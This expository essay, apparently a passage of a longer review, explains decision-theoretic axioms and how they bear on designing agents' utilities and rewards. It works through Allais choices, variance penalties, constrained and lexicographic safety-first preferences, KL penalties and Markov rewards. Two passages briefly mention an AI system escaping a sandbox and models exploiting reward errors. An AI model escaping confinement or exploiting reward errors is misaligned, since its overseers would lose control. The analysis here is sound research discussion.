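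Leonard Savage first gave the usual answers to Allais, then retracted them. Hammond (2022), in *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences*, retells the analogy Savage used to explain why. A man buying a car for $2,134.56 is tempted to add a radio, because $2,228.41 seems much the same price. Then he realises that he would never pay $93.85 for a radio if he already owned the car. A designer who sees no important difference between 10% and 10.09% may be making a similar mistake, since the fast policy injures nine more people in every 10,000 runs. Someone who takes the certain £1000 is less obviously making a mistake.

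### Plans and later choices

Another argument for independence, which Lotito traces to Howard Raiffa's work in 1968, splits the draw into two stages. First the person learns only whether the ball is red. If it isn't, they choose between £1000 for certain and a 19/20 chance of £1200. This choice is the same whether a red ball would have paid nothing (as in A and B) or £1000 (as in C and D). But a person who prefers B to A and C to D plans to gamble in the first game and take the certain money in the second. If they consider only what they can still get once they know the ball isn't red, they will do the same thing in both games, and so abandon one of their plans.

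Hammond extends the argument to every finite decision tree, adapting results he published in 1988. He calls preferences "prerational" if someone can act on them in any such tree without reaching consequences they could have predicted they would regret. Disappointment at bad luck doesn't count as regret here. He proves that prerational preferences must be complete, transitive and independent, and that where probabilities aren't known, they must also meet a version of one of Savage's conditions.

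The argument for independence starts with someone who considers L at least as good as M. With probability p they will get to choose between L and M, and otherwise they will get N. If only what is still available matters, they can choose L when the time comes. Choosing L gives the overall lottery pL + (1 − p)N, whereas choosing M would give pM + (1 − p)N. If their plan is to agree with their later choice, they must also consider the lottery with L at least as good at the start. *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Condition of Expected Utility Theory* makes a related argument that is closer to a money pump.

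Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, argued that risks a person has already borne can properly affect what they now prefer, so the options still available are not all that matters. Someone who doesn't get a red ball in the game with C and D has just lost an 80% chance of £1000, while in the game with A and B they have lost nothing. The mother who tosses a coin for the treat is another example. Once Ben has won, she gives it to him and doesn't want to toss again, although before the toss she preferred tossing to giving it to Ben outright.

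Edward McClennen's answer in 1990 was resolute choice, which is also a reply to money pumps. As Lotito describes it, the resolute person may still dislike what the plan requires when the time comes to act. Machina's chooser has no such conflict, because their preferences after the draw already agree with the plan. A "sophisticated" chooser avoids surprises by predicting their later choices and ruling out any plan they wouldn't carry out, which may mean giving up the plan they like best.

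A machine that executes a fixed policy follows the plan its designer chose. Hammond's argument matters more for machines that recalculate the best action at every step from their present situation. If a designer with Allais's preferences built such a machine, it would depart from the chosen plan.

### Weighing a gamble as a whole

The philosopher Lara Buchak defended Allais's choices in *Risk and Rationality* (2013). She argues that utilities and probabilities don't determine how much a good chance of gain should make up for a poor worst case. That is a question about how to pursue one's ends, and reasonable people answer it differently. The minimum and the spread are features of a gamble as a whole, so how much one result adds to the gamble's value can depend on what else might have happened, contrary to independence.

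Buchak's formula lists the results from worst, x₁, to best. It starts with the utility of the worst and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function r of the probability of getting at least that far:

u(x₁) + r(P(x₂ or better)) · [u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + r(P(x₃ or better)) · [u(x₃) − u(x₂)] + …

The function r never falls as the probability rises, and it leaves 0 and 1 unchanged. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. Someone more cautious might have r(p) = p². With one unit of utility per pound, the four bets then score as follows:

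| Bet | Expected utility | Buchak's formula with r(p) = p² |
|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | 0.2² × 1000 = 40 |
| B | 228 | 0.19² × 1200 ≈ 43.3 |
| C | 1000 | 1000 |
| D | 1028 | 0.99² × 1000 + 0.19² × 200 ≈ 987.3 |

So B beats A and C beats D, even though every pound counts equally. But Hammond's argument applies to these preferences as much as to any others that violate independence. A designer who adopted them would have to state r as well as u, and the kind of question about odds used to calibrate the robot could no longer determine a utility by itself.

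### What a curved utility can express

A utility curve that flattens as the sums grow can usually represent everyday caution while satisfying all four axioms. Thoma (2022), in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, gives the example of preferring £100 for certain to an even chance of £300 or nothing. Utilities of 0, 1 and 1.8 for £0, £100 and £300 represent that preference, since the gamble has an expected utility of 0.9 and the certain £100 has a utility of 1.

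Thoma is more interested in what she calls pure risk aversion, which concerns value itself. An automated rescue centre can send its only team to an accident where it will certainly save one person, or to another where it has a 50% chance of saving three people and a 50% chance of saving nobody. If all lives count equally, the gamble has the higher expected value, 1.5 lives against 1. Thoma thinks many people would still choose the certain rescue, and she finds nothing irrational or immoral in that. The gamble would have the higher expected value even with a 34% chance of success, which makes choosing it seem even less compulsory.

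Whether expected utility theory allows the certain rescue depends on what utility means. If utility measures how good a result is, and saving three lives is three times as good as saving one, the centre must gamble. If it only represents preferences, as a VNM utility does, then utilities of 0, 1 and 1.8 are as acceptable for lives as for pounds, and the centre may choose the certain rescue. Thoma objects that designers tend to assume, without saying so, that utility measures how good a result is. They write an objective function to specify how much each goal matters, then build the agent to maximise its expected value. A designer who awards one point per life because lives are equal has also chosen, perhaps without noticing, to make the machine indifferent to risk.

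A curved utility can't make Allais's choices, or those of the designer with the forklift, consistent with expected utility, because the algebra above holds for any utilities. *Why MEU?* suggests describing the outcomes more fully, so that losing under D becomes "£0 and incurred an avoidable risk". This is awkward for a robot, because whether a risk was avoidable depends on the policies the designer turned down, which don't appear in the robot's log.

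### Subtracting the variance

A common way to make an agent cautious is to have it maximise its average return minus some multiple of the variance, which is the average squared distance from that average. Suppose the multiple is 2. A certain return of 1 scores 1, and a certain return of 0 scores 0. A gamble that returns 1 with probability 0.25 and 0 otherwise has an average of 0.25 and a variance of 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875, so it scores 0.25 − 2 × 0.1875 = −0.125. The agent would therefore choose a certain 0 over the gamble, even though the gamble never returns less than 0 and sometimes returns 1.

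This violates independence. A certain 1 is preferred to a certain 0, so a one-quarter chance of 1, with 0 otherwise, should also be preferred to a certain 0. The other three axioms hold, since the score is a single number that changes smoothly with the probabilities. In general, a chance p of winning 1 scores p(2p − 1), which is negative when p is between 0 and one half. Reducing the multiple to 0.5 fixes this example, but the problem returns if the prize is 4 instead of 1. Both Buchak's formula and a utility function that flattens but never falls can make an agent as cautious as desired without counting a chance of gain as a loss.

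Bowling and colleagues discuss a case in which chance gives the agent a reward of 0 or 1, and the agent then picks a second reward of 0 or 1. With a large enough variance penalty, the best policy is to pick the opposite of what chance gave. For example, suppose chance gives 1 a quarter of the time and the score is the expected total reward minus twice its variance. Always picking 1 scores 0.875, while picking the opposite scores 1 because the total is always 1. They attribute the problem to their fifth axiom, the extra condition for splitting a utility into a reward for each step, and say that enlarging the state overcomes it.

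That is right, but only about the behaviour in this environment. An agent that remembers the first reward can pick the opposite, and that policy is best under a utility of 1 for traces with unequal rewards and 0 for all others. But ranking lotteries by the variance penalty violates independence, the third axiom, and more memory won't change the −0.125. Any utility on traces that matches the penalty in this environment will disagree with it in some other environment.

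### A cap on expected harm

Another approach keeps harm out of the main objective and limits it separately. In a constrained decision process, the agent maximises one expected reward while keeping the expected totals of others within bounds. Suppose the delivery robot's designer wants the highest chance of an on-time delivery, subject to a risk of injury of at most 0.0005 per run, and prefers anything within that cap to anything outside it. The fast policy has a risk of 0.001, so the careful policy beats it. Now mix each of them half and half with leaving the robot in the depot:

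| | On time | Injury | Within the cap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0.999 | 0.001 | No |
| Careful | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Half fast, half depot | 0.4995 | 0.0005 | Yes |
| Half careful, half depot | 0 | 0 | Yes |

The mixture with the fast policy is now preferred, so the preference has reversed. Bowling and colleagues give an example with the same structure, in which an agent moves twice, going left or right each time. Going left twice breaks the constraint, so an even chance of right-left and right-right is preferred to it. If each option is mixed equally with right-right, both mixtures satisfy the constraint, and the one that includes left-left earns more of the main reward.

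Replacing the cap on injuries with a penalty does not reproduce the designer's preferences. Suppose an on-time delivery scores 1, a late delivery or none scores 0, and an injury subtracts λ. The fast policy then has an expected score of 0.999 − 0.001λ, so it beats the careful one if λ is below 999, ties at 999, and loses if λ is above 999. Under the cap, the designer most prefers a coin toss between the two policies, which gives a 0.4995 chance of an on-time delivery and carries exactly the permitted risk. No value of λ makes the coin toss strictly best, because no utility on traces favours a randomised policy over every deterministic one. Csaba Szepesvári showed in 2020 that constrained problems generally cannot be turned into ordinary ones in this way.

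If a safety regulator set the cap, it removes some lotteries from the menu, and the designer's own ranking can still satisfy independence. The coin toss can then be the single best permitted policy, because the fast policy on its own is forbidden. If the cap is supposed to express what the designer wants, it is a strange preference, because it lets the robot cross the loading bay as dangerously as ever provided it does so on only half the days.

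### A penalty for leaving the reference policy

Companies that train language models on human judgements usually subtract a charge from the reward when the model departs from a reference policy, typically the model as it was before this stage of training. The charge is a Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. If π(h) is the new policy's probability for trace h, π₀(h) is the reference policy's, R(h) is the reward and w is the weight of the penalty, the objective is

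Σ π(h) · [R(h) − w · ln(π(h)/π₀(h))].

Take two traces with rewards of 1 and 0, a reference policy that produces each half the time, and w = 1:

| Policy | Average reward | KL charge | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the better trace | 1 | 0.693 | 0.307 |
| Always the worse trace | 0 | 0.693 | −0.693 |
| Better 73%, worse 27% | 0.730 | 0.110 | 0.620 |

Independence implies that a mixture of two lotteries can't be better than both. Here the mixture is better than both, because the number in square brackets depends on the policy as well as the trace. A VNM utility gives each trace one number, but here the better trace counts for 0.307 if the policy always produces it and about 0.62 if the policy produces it 73% of the time. Diamond's coin toss looked similar, but the designer could deal with it by recording the toss. No record of the run would help here, because the bracketed number depends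 on how often the policy would have done something else.

The scale of the rewards matters too, even though multiplying a VNM utility by a positive number doesn't change the preferences it represents. Multiplying these two rewards by five raises the best policy's chance of producing the better trace from 73% to over 99%.

A possible defence is that the penalty expresses something a designer could reasonably want. When the reference policy is even, as in the table, the KL penalty amounts to a bonus for entropy, which measures how evenly a policy spreads its choices. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, sets out axioms that lead to exactly this bonus. He separates chance, meaning what the environment does, from choice, meaning what the agent does. Independence applies only to chance: the agent's preferences between lotteries over deterministic policies must satisfy the usual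 axioms. Where the agent itself chooses, better actions must be more likely, improving an option must never make the whole set of options worse, and two further conditions must hold:

- The ratio between the probabilities of two actions depends only on the difference in their values.
- The probability of an action depends only on how much value the agent would lose if that action were removed.

With three or more actions, one family of policies satisfies these conditions. The agent picks each action with probability proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is the action's value and β is positive, and it counts entropy as a bonus with weight 1/β. The exponential comes from the condition on probability ratios. For actions a, b and c, the ratio between a and c is the product of the ratios between a and b and between b and c, while the corresponding differences in value add, and only an exponential function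 turns sums into products.

Pitis interprets the bonus as the value of choosing an outcome rather than having the same outcome imposed. He regards including it as a design decision about whether the agent values its own ability to choose. He also says that his axioms don't explain why choice is valuable, and that his argument depends heavily on the condition about removing an action. So the bonus can be part of a coherent system, but a designer still needs a reason to want it, and ranking traces doesn't obviously provide one. If the rewards of 1 and 0 are right, an agent that produces the worse trace 27% of the time earns on average 0.27 less per run than one that always produces the better trace, with no offsetting benefit to the designer.

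The condition on ratios can also give undesirable results. Pitis imagines a language model choosing among eleven equally good replies, ten of which are paraphrases of one another. The rule gives the paraphrases about 91% of the probability together, just because there are more of them. He only sketches the corresponding condition for KL penalties with an uneven reference policy, which is what language models have in practice.

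The penalty makes better sense as an aid to training. Randomness helps an agent explore, and a model that stays near its reference policy has less opportunity to exploit errors in the reward. Pitis proves that reducing the entropy bonus's weight never lowers the actual expected return, so a designer who fully trusted the rewards would remove the bonus at the end of training. When the rewards are doubtful, keeping it can be sensible as a precaution against having the wrong utility. Designers who want variety, for instance so that a storytelling assistant doesn't tell everybody the same story, can treat many conversations as one trace and give higher utility to traces in which the stories differ.

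### One robot or the whole fleet

The number of runs judged together also matters for risk. Thoma's version of this question, which she calls the moral proxy problem, is whether an artificial agent decides on behalf of its individual user or the people who control many such agents at once, such as designers and regulators. She argues that users and controllers should treat risk differently.

Suppose the rescue centre faces its choice 100 times, independently. Always choosing the certain rescue saves 100 people. Always gambling saves 150 on average, with less than a 0.5% chance of saving fewer than 100, so refusing the gamble now looks unreasonable. Thoma's other case is a self-driving car approaching a stumbling pedestrian. Staying in its lane carries a 0.3% chance of killing the pedestrian, while changing lanes carries a 0.1% chance of a crash that kills two people in another car. A driver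 might well stay in lane to rule out two deaths. Over 100,000 independent cases, however, staying in lane kills 300 people on average, while changing lanes kills 200 on average and has only about a 0.7% chance of killing more than 250.

Paul Samuelson pointed out that refusing a gamble once but accepting it a hundred times is hard to reconcile with expected utility theory. Thoma replies that the driver and the manufacturer can both be consistent, because the driver faces the single gamble and the manufacturer faces the repeated one. But the car can have only one program. If it serves the driver, the car should perhaps have adjustable risk settings, or be programmed with the most cautious attitude that a reasonable driver might hold, and more people will almost certainly die overall. If it serves the manufacturer or the regulator, companies and governments take over decisions that individuals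 used to make, and users have to live with choices they would have rejected. Thoma doesn't settle which is right, but she thinks the conflict makes it harder to say that users and designers share responsibility, since each could be blamed for a choice that was justifiable only from the other's position.

Both of her calculations depend on the cases being independent and on early losses not restricting later choices. *Why MEU?* describes a startup investment that pays back ten times the stake with probability 0.2 and otherwise loses it. An investor who puts in a new £100,000 every year for ten years has an 89% chance of finishing with at least the £1 million they would have had by saving it, whereas one who stakes everything each time is almost certain to go bankrupt.

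For robots, the weak point is the assumption that the cases are independent. If 1,000 robots each have a separate 0.001 chance of injuring someone on a given day, there is one injury a day on average, and more than five on fewer than one day in a thousand. But robots of the same model run the same software. Suppose instead that a faulty update has a 0.001 chance of making all 1,000 injure someone on the same day. The average is still one injury a day, and each robot still has the same lottery. A designer who assigns utilities to single runs and adds them up can't distinguish the two situations. If the designer treats the whole fleet's day as a single trace, 1,000 injuries together can count as more than 1,000 times as bad as one without violating any of the four axioms. The manufacturer may therefore have reason to be more cautious than any single user when a fault could affect every machine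 at once.

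## Continuity and outcomes that no odds can offset

The delivery robot's designer judged a late delivery exactly as good as a punctual one with a 0.0005 risk of injuring someone. A more cautious designer could choose a far smaller risk, but under continuity it can't be zero, because a punctual delivery with no risk of injury is better than a late one. At any risk below the chosen level, the punctual delivery is the better choice. Anyone who accepts continuity therefore accepts that some nonzero risk of injury is worth taking so that a parcel arrives sooner.

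### Small steps to a large risk

Some people think no probability of injuring a stranger is small enough to justify a customer's convenience, because convenience is the wrong kind of thing to weigh against injury. The usual reply is that people make this trade all the time. Driving to a shop for milk slightly raises the chance of killing a pedestrian, yet hardly anyone thinks the trip is wrong. This shows that most people's preferences come closer to satisfying continuity than they might say, but it doesn't show that refusing the trade would be irrational.

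The philosopher Larry Temkin argued that if continuity holds in easy cases, it also holds in extreme ones, given transitivity and the substitution of equally good things. *Unacceptable Risks and the Continuity Axiom* (Jensen, 2012) describes Temkin's argument with a sequence of outcomes from A down to Z. Continuity looks harmless in the easy cases, where the possible loss is small, but doubtful in the extreme case of A, B and Z, where A is only slightly better than B and Z is far worse than both.

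Suppose a designer finds a late delivery exactly as good as a 99% chance of an on-time delivery and a 1% chance of bruising someone's foot. The designer also finds the bruise exactly as good as a 99% chance of a late delivery and a 1% chance of breaking someone's wrist. Substituting the second lottery for the bruise in the first gives

late ~ 0.99 on time + 0.0099 late + 0.0001 broken wrist.

Independence lets the designer remove the 0.0099 chance of "late" from both sides. A late delivery is then exactly as good as an on-time one with a 1 in 9,901 risk of a broken wrist. A few more steps of the same kind extend the comparison to a risk of death.

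*Value and Unacceptable Risk* (2005) finds a flaw in Temkin's argument but supplies a better proof. It suggests that the best response may be to doubt continuity even in the easy cases, because continuity there gives rise to a sorites, the puzzle in which removing one grain from a heap always leaves a heap, yet removing enough grains does not. A designer who refuses every risk of death must reject some step in the sequence of worsening injuries, but will find it hard to say whether continuity fails between a bruise and a broken wrist or between a broken leg and a broken back.

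### One chance in a billion

No real robot is perfectly safe, even under the careful policy described earlier. Suppose that at walking pace the robot has a one-in-a-billion chance of injuring someone on each run, that every other policy that delivers the parcel has at least that chance, and that the idle policy has none. A designer who puts safety strictly first, and considers deliveries only to break exact ties, must then leave the robot in the depot. A company making a million careful deliveries a day would injure someone about once every three years, and this designer would give up all the deliveries to avoid that injury.

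The designer might answer that a parked robot isn't safe either, since its battery could catch fire on the charger. If that risk is two in a billion, a robot that puts safety first will go out, because driving is safer than charging. But it would go out even if nobody wanted the parcels. If the parcels contain medicine, failing to deliver them can also harm people. Counting that harm makes safety a better guide, though the choice still depends on which of two tiny risks is smaller.

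### A list of utilities instead of one

In 1954 the mathematician Melvin Hausner worked out what is left when preferences satisfy completeness, transitivity and independence but not continuity. Each trace gets a list of utilities, and each lottery gets the list of their averages. The lists follow dictionary order, so the first entry decides, the second matters only if the first entries are equal, and so on. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, state the theorem for finite lists: the three axioms hold if and only if some such lists rank the lotteries as the designer does. If continuity also holds, one number is enough, and the result is von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. For the robot, two are enough:

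| | First entry | Second entry |
|---|---|---|
| On time | 0 | 1 |
| Late | 0 | 0.75 |
| Depot | 0 | 0 |
| Injury | −1 | 0 |
| Fast policy | −0.001 | 0.999 |
| Careful policy | −0.000000001 | about 0.75 |
| Idle policy | 0 | 0 |

The designer may stretch or shift either entry, as with a VNM utility, and may also add any multiple of the first entry to the second. This addition does not change the preferences, because the second entry matters only when comparing lotteries whose first entries are equal. It can change the second entry for injury from 0 to 50 or −50, so the table does not show how many late deliveries an injury is worth.

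The length of the list depends on the preferences. *A Study of Lexicographic Expected Utility* derives the hierarchy by sorting "preference intervals", the gaps between a better lottery and a worse one, into classes. For the robot, suitable odds can balance the gap between on time and late against the gap between late and depot, so both gaps belong to the same class. The drop to injury belongs to a higher class.

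Shakerinava and colleagues assume that the list is finite, which is always true if there are finitely many traces. The list may be infinite if runs can have any length. For example, a designer might compare two lotteries by finding the longest run to which they give different probabilities, and prefer the lottery that makes that run more likely. These preferences satisfy Hausner's three axioms, but each length needs its own entry, so no finite list can represent them.

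### A single unsafe outcome

Hausner's theorem leaves the number of entries open, so Shakerinava and colleagues looked for a simple condition that leads to exactly two. Under their Safety First axiom, one outcome is unsafe, and any lottery with a positive chance of it is worse than any lottery with none. They also assume that completeness, transitivity and independence hold for all lotteries, that continuity holds among the safe ones, and that some safe outcome is better than another. The utilities must then have the form in the robot's table, where the first entry is −1 for the unsafe outcome and 0 for every other outcome.

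Safety First compares only risky lotteries with safe ones, but independence extends it to pairs of risky ones. If two policies have injury risks of 0.001 and 0.002, the designer can remove the shared 0.001 chance of injury from both lotteries. Only the second lottery then carries any risk, so the first is better, however many parcels the second delivers. *Elementary non-Archimedean utility theory* had proved a similar theorem for preferences that are continuous over one set of outcomes and incommensurable outside it. Utilities without continuity are called "non-Archimedean".

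The axiom allows only one level of disaster. If a designer puts every injury at that level, they must treat a bruise as being as bad as a death. If they put only death there, they must trade injuries against minutes of delay at some rate. Putting deaths, injuries and delays on three separate levels requires Hausner's more general result.

To deal with runs of several steps, Shakerinava and colleagues add an axiom called Memorylessness. Each event at the start of a run must either leave the designer's preferences about what follows unchanged, or make everything that follows equally good, which in effect ends the run. The utility can then be worked out backwards from the last step. If the rest of the run has entries (s, v), a safe event e that doesn't end the run changes them to

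(s, (1 + s) · r(e) + γ(e) · v),

where r(e) is the event's reward and γ(e) is a positive multiplier. Since 1 + s is the probability that the rest of the run is safe, the reward counts only in that proportion. If the robot earns 1 for its first parcel and then has a 10% risk of injuring someone on the way to the second, the first parcel counts for 0.9. An injury at the end of the day cancels everything the robot earned before it.

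Giving up continuity changes little in the theory of optimal policies. In an ordinary Markov decision process, where the current state determines the probabilities of what comes next, some deterministic policy that depends only on the current state is best from every starting point. Shakerinava and colleagues prove the same for lexicographic processes. In constrained decision processes, however, the best policy based on the current state may depend on where the agent starts and may have to randomise. Bowling and colleagues showed that constrained processes violate both continuity and independence, and Shakerinava and colleagues attribute the difference in optimal policies to the loss of independence.

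Their proof assumes that the multiplier on every entry is below 1, so that events matter less the further they are in the future. But in the formula above, s passes from step to step unchanged, so safety has a multiplier of exactly 1. Their theorem about policies therefore doesn't cover the safety case that motivated the work. For runs of a fixed length, a different theorem, described below, guarantees a deterministic optimal policy without any multipliers.

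The problem is more serious when the agent has an opponent. Fishburn, in *On the Foundations of Game Theory*, showed that a finite game between two players with exactly opposed interests may have no equilibrium if their utilities are non-Archimedean. Suppose a security robot guards either the front or the back door, and a burglar tries one of them. The robot prioritises catching the burglar and breaks ties by saving battery, and guarding the front uses less battery. The burglar's preferences are the reverse. If the burglar is equally likely to try either door, the robot has the same chance of a catch at both, so it always guards the front to save battery, and the burglar does better at the back. If the burglar favours one door even slightly, the robot always guards that door, and the burglar should switch to the other. With a single utility that combined both criteria, the burglar could favour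 the back just enough to offset the battery saved at the front, and the robot would be indifferent between the doors.

### When the second criterion counts

The robot's second criterion matters only when two policies have exactly the same chance of injury, and designers rarely know chances exactly. Suppose two policies have the same true risk, one in a million per run, and the designer simulates ten million runs of each. Each policy should injure about ten simulated people, but the two counts will match only about 9% of the time. When they differ, a designer who relies on these estimates chooses the policy with the lower count without considering deliveries. More data makes this worse, because with a billion runs of each policy the counts will be near 1,000 and will match less than 1% of the time. With a single utility function, a tiny error in the estimated risk changes the score only slightly,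 and a large difference in deliveries can outweigh it.

In an example from Shakerinava and colleagues, an agent goes left because that route is safer, giving up a high reward on its right. From another state, where both routes are equally safe, it goes right and takes the reward. The routes tie because the example assigns a 0.1 chance of disaster to leaving certain states and no chance to leaving the others. In real applications, ties are most likely when the first criterion concerns something the agent fully controls. For example, many policies are certain to obey the rule "never enter the loading bay while the sensor shows a person", so the designer can choose among them by speed. Shakerinava and colleagues suggest confining an AI system to a sandbox as a possible first priority. That case is less clear, because whether the system stays confined depends on more than its own actions, and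 two policies are unlikely to have exactly the same chance of escape.

An obvious repair is to allow some slack, as in a lexicographic planning method that Kyle Wray and colleagues published in 2015. The simplest way is to treat two risks as equal if they differ by less than some margin. Suppose the margin is 1.5 in a billion, and three policies have risks of 1, 2 and 3 in a billion, with the riskier ones being faster. The second policy then beats the first on speed, the third beats the second on speed, and the first beats the third on safety, so the preferences form a cycle. Measuring the margin from the safest available policy avoids the cycle, but then the designer chooses the second policy when all three are available and the third when the first is withdrawn. Either way, a designer who allows slack accepts a little more risk for a faster delivery, which the absolute prohibition was supposed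 to prevent.

Another option is to drop the second criterion. *VNM expected utility theory*, a forum post, suggests reading von Neumann and Morgenstern's "equally good" as not caring enough about the difference to give up any chance of something important. The first column of the robot's table is then a VNM utility on its own, and the preferences it represents satisfy all four axioms, but it never gives the robot a reason to deliver anything.

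A designer who wants something close to an absolute prohibition can keep continuity and give injury a very low utility. If a late delivery has utility 0.75 and staying in the depot has utility 0, the robot will stay in the depot at a one-in-a-billion risk of injury as long as injury has a utility below about −750 million. Shakerinava and colleagues acknowledge that a single reward may be enough in a known, fixed environment. But if injury has a utility of −1 billion and the risk in another building is one in a trillion, the expected loss from injuries is 0.001, and the robot goes out. Whatever utility the designer gives injury, the robot will accept a small enough risk of it. The strict safety-first designer objects to this, but most designers would probably welcome it.

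### Optimal policies without a utility function

The safety-first designer has no utility function but can still rank every lottery. Colaço Carr, Panangaden and Precup (2023) show in *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies* that such a ranking does not always settle what an agent should do. They consider runs of a fixed length with finitely many observations and actions, in environments that may depend on the whole past. Their definition of an optimal policy is stricter than being the best plan at the start. After every past that could occur, the policy must lead to a lottery at least as good as the one any other policy leads to.

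In their counterexample, adapted here to a robot, the robot acts twice, each time either sounding its horn or staying silent. Between the two actions, it sees a green or a red light with equal probability. If every trace in a lottery begins with silence and then a green light, the designer prefers more horn blasts on average. In all other lotteries, the designer prefers fewer. Before the run, no policy can guarantee a green light, so the best plan is never to sound the horn. But once the robot has stayed silent and seen green, only traces that begin that way remain possible, so it should sound the horn. No policy can meet both requirements, so none is optimal, even though the designer's preferences are complete and transitive.

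Some complete rankings have no best plan even at the start. Suppose the designer wants the highest possible chance of an on-time delivery but requires an injury risk strictly below 0.0005. Sending the robot fast with probability 0.499, and carefully otherwise, is better than sending it fast with probability 0.49, but 0.4999 is better still, and so on without end.

To guarantee an optimal policy, Colaço Carr and colleagues add a condition they call consistency. If L is at least as good as M, then mixing each with the same N in the same proportion must leave L's mixture at least as good as M's. Independence also requires the converse. Under consistency alone, mixing can turn a strict preference into a tie but not reverse it. The designer with the horn violates even this weaker condition.

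With completeness, transitivity and consistency, there is always a deterministic optimal policy, which we can find by working backwards from the last action. After each past there are finitely many actions, so at least one leads to a lottery as good as any of the others. We choose that action, then go back a step and choose again, keeping the later choices fixed. By consistency, improving what follows each observation can't make the overall mixture worse, so the finished policy is at least as good as any other from every point. More generally, a policy is optimal if no single change of action, after any past, leads to a better lottery.

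If the designer's preferences do come from rewards, this condition becomes the Bellman equation, the standard tool of reinforcement learning:

V(h) = r(h) + max over a of Σ P(o | h, a) · V(h, a, o).

Here V(h) is the expected reward still to come after the past h, including the reward r(h) at that point, and the sum is over the next observation o. The procedure is the same with or without a utility function, but without one the designer has to compare whole lotteries after every past, whereas V(h) is a single number that a machine can store and estimate from samples.

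Limited memory causes a separate problem. Colaço Carr and colleagues prove that a forgetful agent can behave optimally if and only if, whenever it can't tell equally long histories apart, at least one action is optimal after all of them. A robot that has forgotten which of two customers ordered the parcel can't behave optimally if the customers live in opposite directions, because no direction is optimal for both.

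### An unacceptable risk

The theorem applies to lexicographic preferences, and also to a cruder kind of safety-first preference that Colaço Carr and colleagues use to separate consistency from independence. Let x be the probability that a lottery gives to some unacceptable event. If x is zero, the lottery's score is its expected utility. If x is positive, its score is β · eˣ, where β is a number below every trace's utility. For the example to work, β must also be negative, since otherwise more risk would mean a higher score. With β = −1 and the utilities from the second column of the robot's table, the scores are as follows:

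| Lottery | Chance of injury | Score |
|---|---|---|
| On time for certain | 0 | 1 |
| Late for certain | 0 | 0.75 |
| Depot for certain | 0 | 0 |
| 0.999 on time, 0.001 injury | 0.001 | −1.001 |
| 0.999 depot, 0.001 injury | 0.001 | −1.001 |
| Injury for certain | 1 | −2.718 |

Continuity fails because a mixture of on-time delivery and injury scores either 1 or less than −1, never the 0.75 of a late delivery. Independence fails because on-time delivery is better than the depot, but mixing each with a small chance of injury makes them equally good. Consistency allows that tie, so the designer has a deterministic optimal policy even though no reward function represents the ranking.

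Deliveries can still matter to this designer when some risk is unavoidable, because an optimal policy must be best after every past. Suppose the robot has to pass a doorway where the risk of injury is 0.001 whatever it does, and the route beyond is completely safe. At the start of the run, delivering on time and parking just past the doorway have the same score, because both carry that risk. Once the robot is past the doorway, no risk remains and delivering scores higher, so an optimal policy delivers.

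A utility function with only the values 0 and 1 could make this policy optimal, as it could any deterministic policy. But it wouldn't reproduce the rest of the designer's ranking, which the designer needs if the robot can't carry out the optimal policy.

### A framework that fits every preference

Chu and Halpern relax the theory much further in *Great Expectations. Part I*. They replace probabilities with "plausibilities", which can be words such as "likely", and allow utilities to be words such as "terrible". They also let any operations that satisfy a few basic rules replace multiplication and addition, and allow any way of comparing the results. To find an act's generalised expected utility, they "multiply" the plausibility of each utility by that utility and "add" the products.

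Suppose the delivery robot's designer can't decide whether the fast policy's risk of injury is 0.0002 or 0.002. On the original scale, with injury at 0 and on-time delivery at 1, the fast policy scores 0.9998 or 0.998. The careful policy scores 0.9995 in both cases if it always delivers late and never injures anyone. If one pair of scores ranks above another only when it is at least as high in both places and higher in at least one, the designer has no preference between the policies. If pairs are ranked by their lower score, the designer prefers the careful policy. Chu and Halpern's framework includes both rules, which differ only in how they order the pairs.

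Their main theorem is that every preference relation between acts has a generalised expected utility, even if it is cyclic or incomplete. The proof uses each result as its own utility and each set of circumstances as its own plausibility. "Multiplying" pairs a set of circumstances with a result, and "adding" collects the pairs. An act's expected utility is therefore a list of what the act leads to in each circumstance, which is the act itself. The proof then ranks these expected utilities in the same way as the preferences rank the acts.

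Chu and Halpern anticipate the complaint that such a theory gives no guidance, and call its generality "a feature, not a bug". They want a common language for comparing decision rules, and they show which restriction on the framework corresponds to each of Savage's postulates. That is a good reason to have the framework, but it doesn't help a designer decide what to want. Every preference relation has a generalised expected utility, so a designer who finds one learns nothing about whether their preferences make sense. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is informative because it requires ordinary probabilities and real-valued utilities, combined by multiplication and addition, and a designer's preferences can fail to fit that form.

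## From a utility for whole traces to a reward for each step

A VNM utility scores a run once it is over. If a learning agent takes a thousand actions and then gets a bad score, it can't tell which action caused it. Most reinforcement learning methods therefore give the agent a reward at every step and train it to maximize the total. There are also far fewer kinds of step than possible traces. The sweeping robot has only four kinds of step, one for each pairing of a reading with an action, but over a million possible ten-step traces.

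Sutton's reward hypothesis implies that such totals can express any goal. Whether this is true depends largely on how much of the past each step's reward can be based on.

### The change in utility

If the reward may depend on the whole past, the four axioms are enough. Let h be the trace so far and t the next step, and treat a partial trace as a run that stops there. Bowling and colleagues define the reward for t as the change in utility it brings:

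r(t; h) = u(ht) − u(h).

Over a run of three steps, with ∅ for the empty trace, the rewards add up to

[u(t₁) − u(∅)] + [u(t₁t₂) − u(t₁)] + [u(t₁t₂t₃) − u(t₁t₂)] = u(t₁t₂t₃) − u(∅).

The intermediate utilities cancel, and the designer can set u(∅) to 0, so the total is the utility of the whole trace.

In this form the reward hypothesis is trivially true, but it saves the designer no work, because the designer needs a utility for every partial trace before calculating any reward. Whoever sends the rewards must also remember everything that has happened, which an agent or observer with limited memory may not be able to do. The interesting question is when a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest step, can represent the same utility.

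### Preferences that ignore the past

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh answer this by adding one axiom at a time. Their memorylessness axiom requires that putting the same step in front of two lotteries never changes which is better:

L ≽ M exactly when tL ≽ tM,

where tL means that t happens and L follows. In their setting a step consists of a state, an action and the next state, and L and M must both start where t ends.

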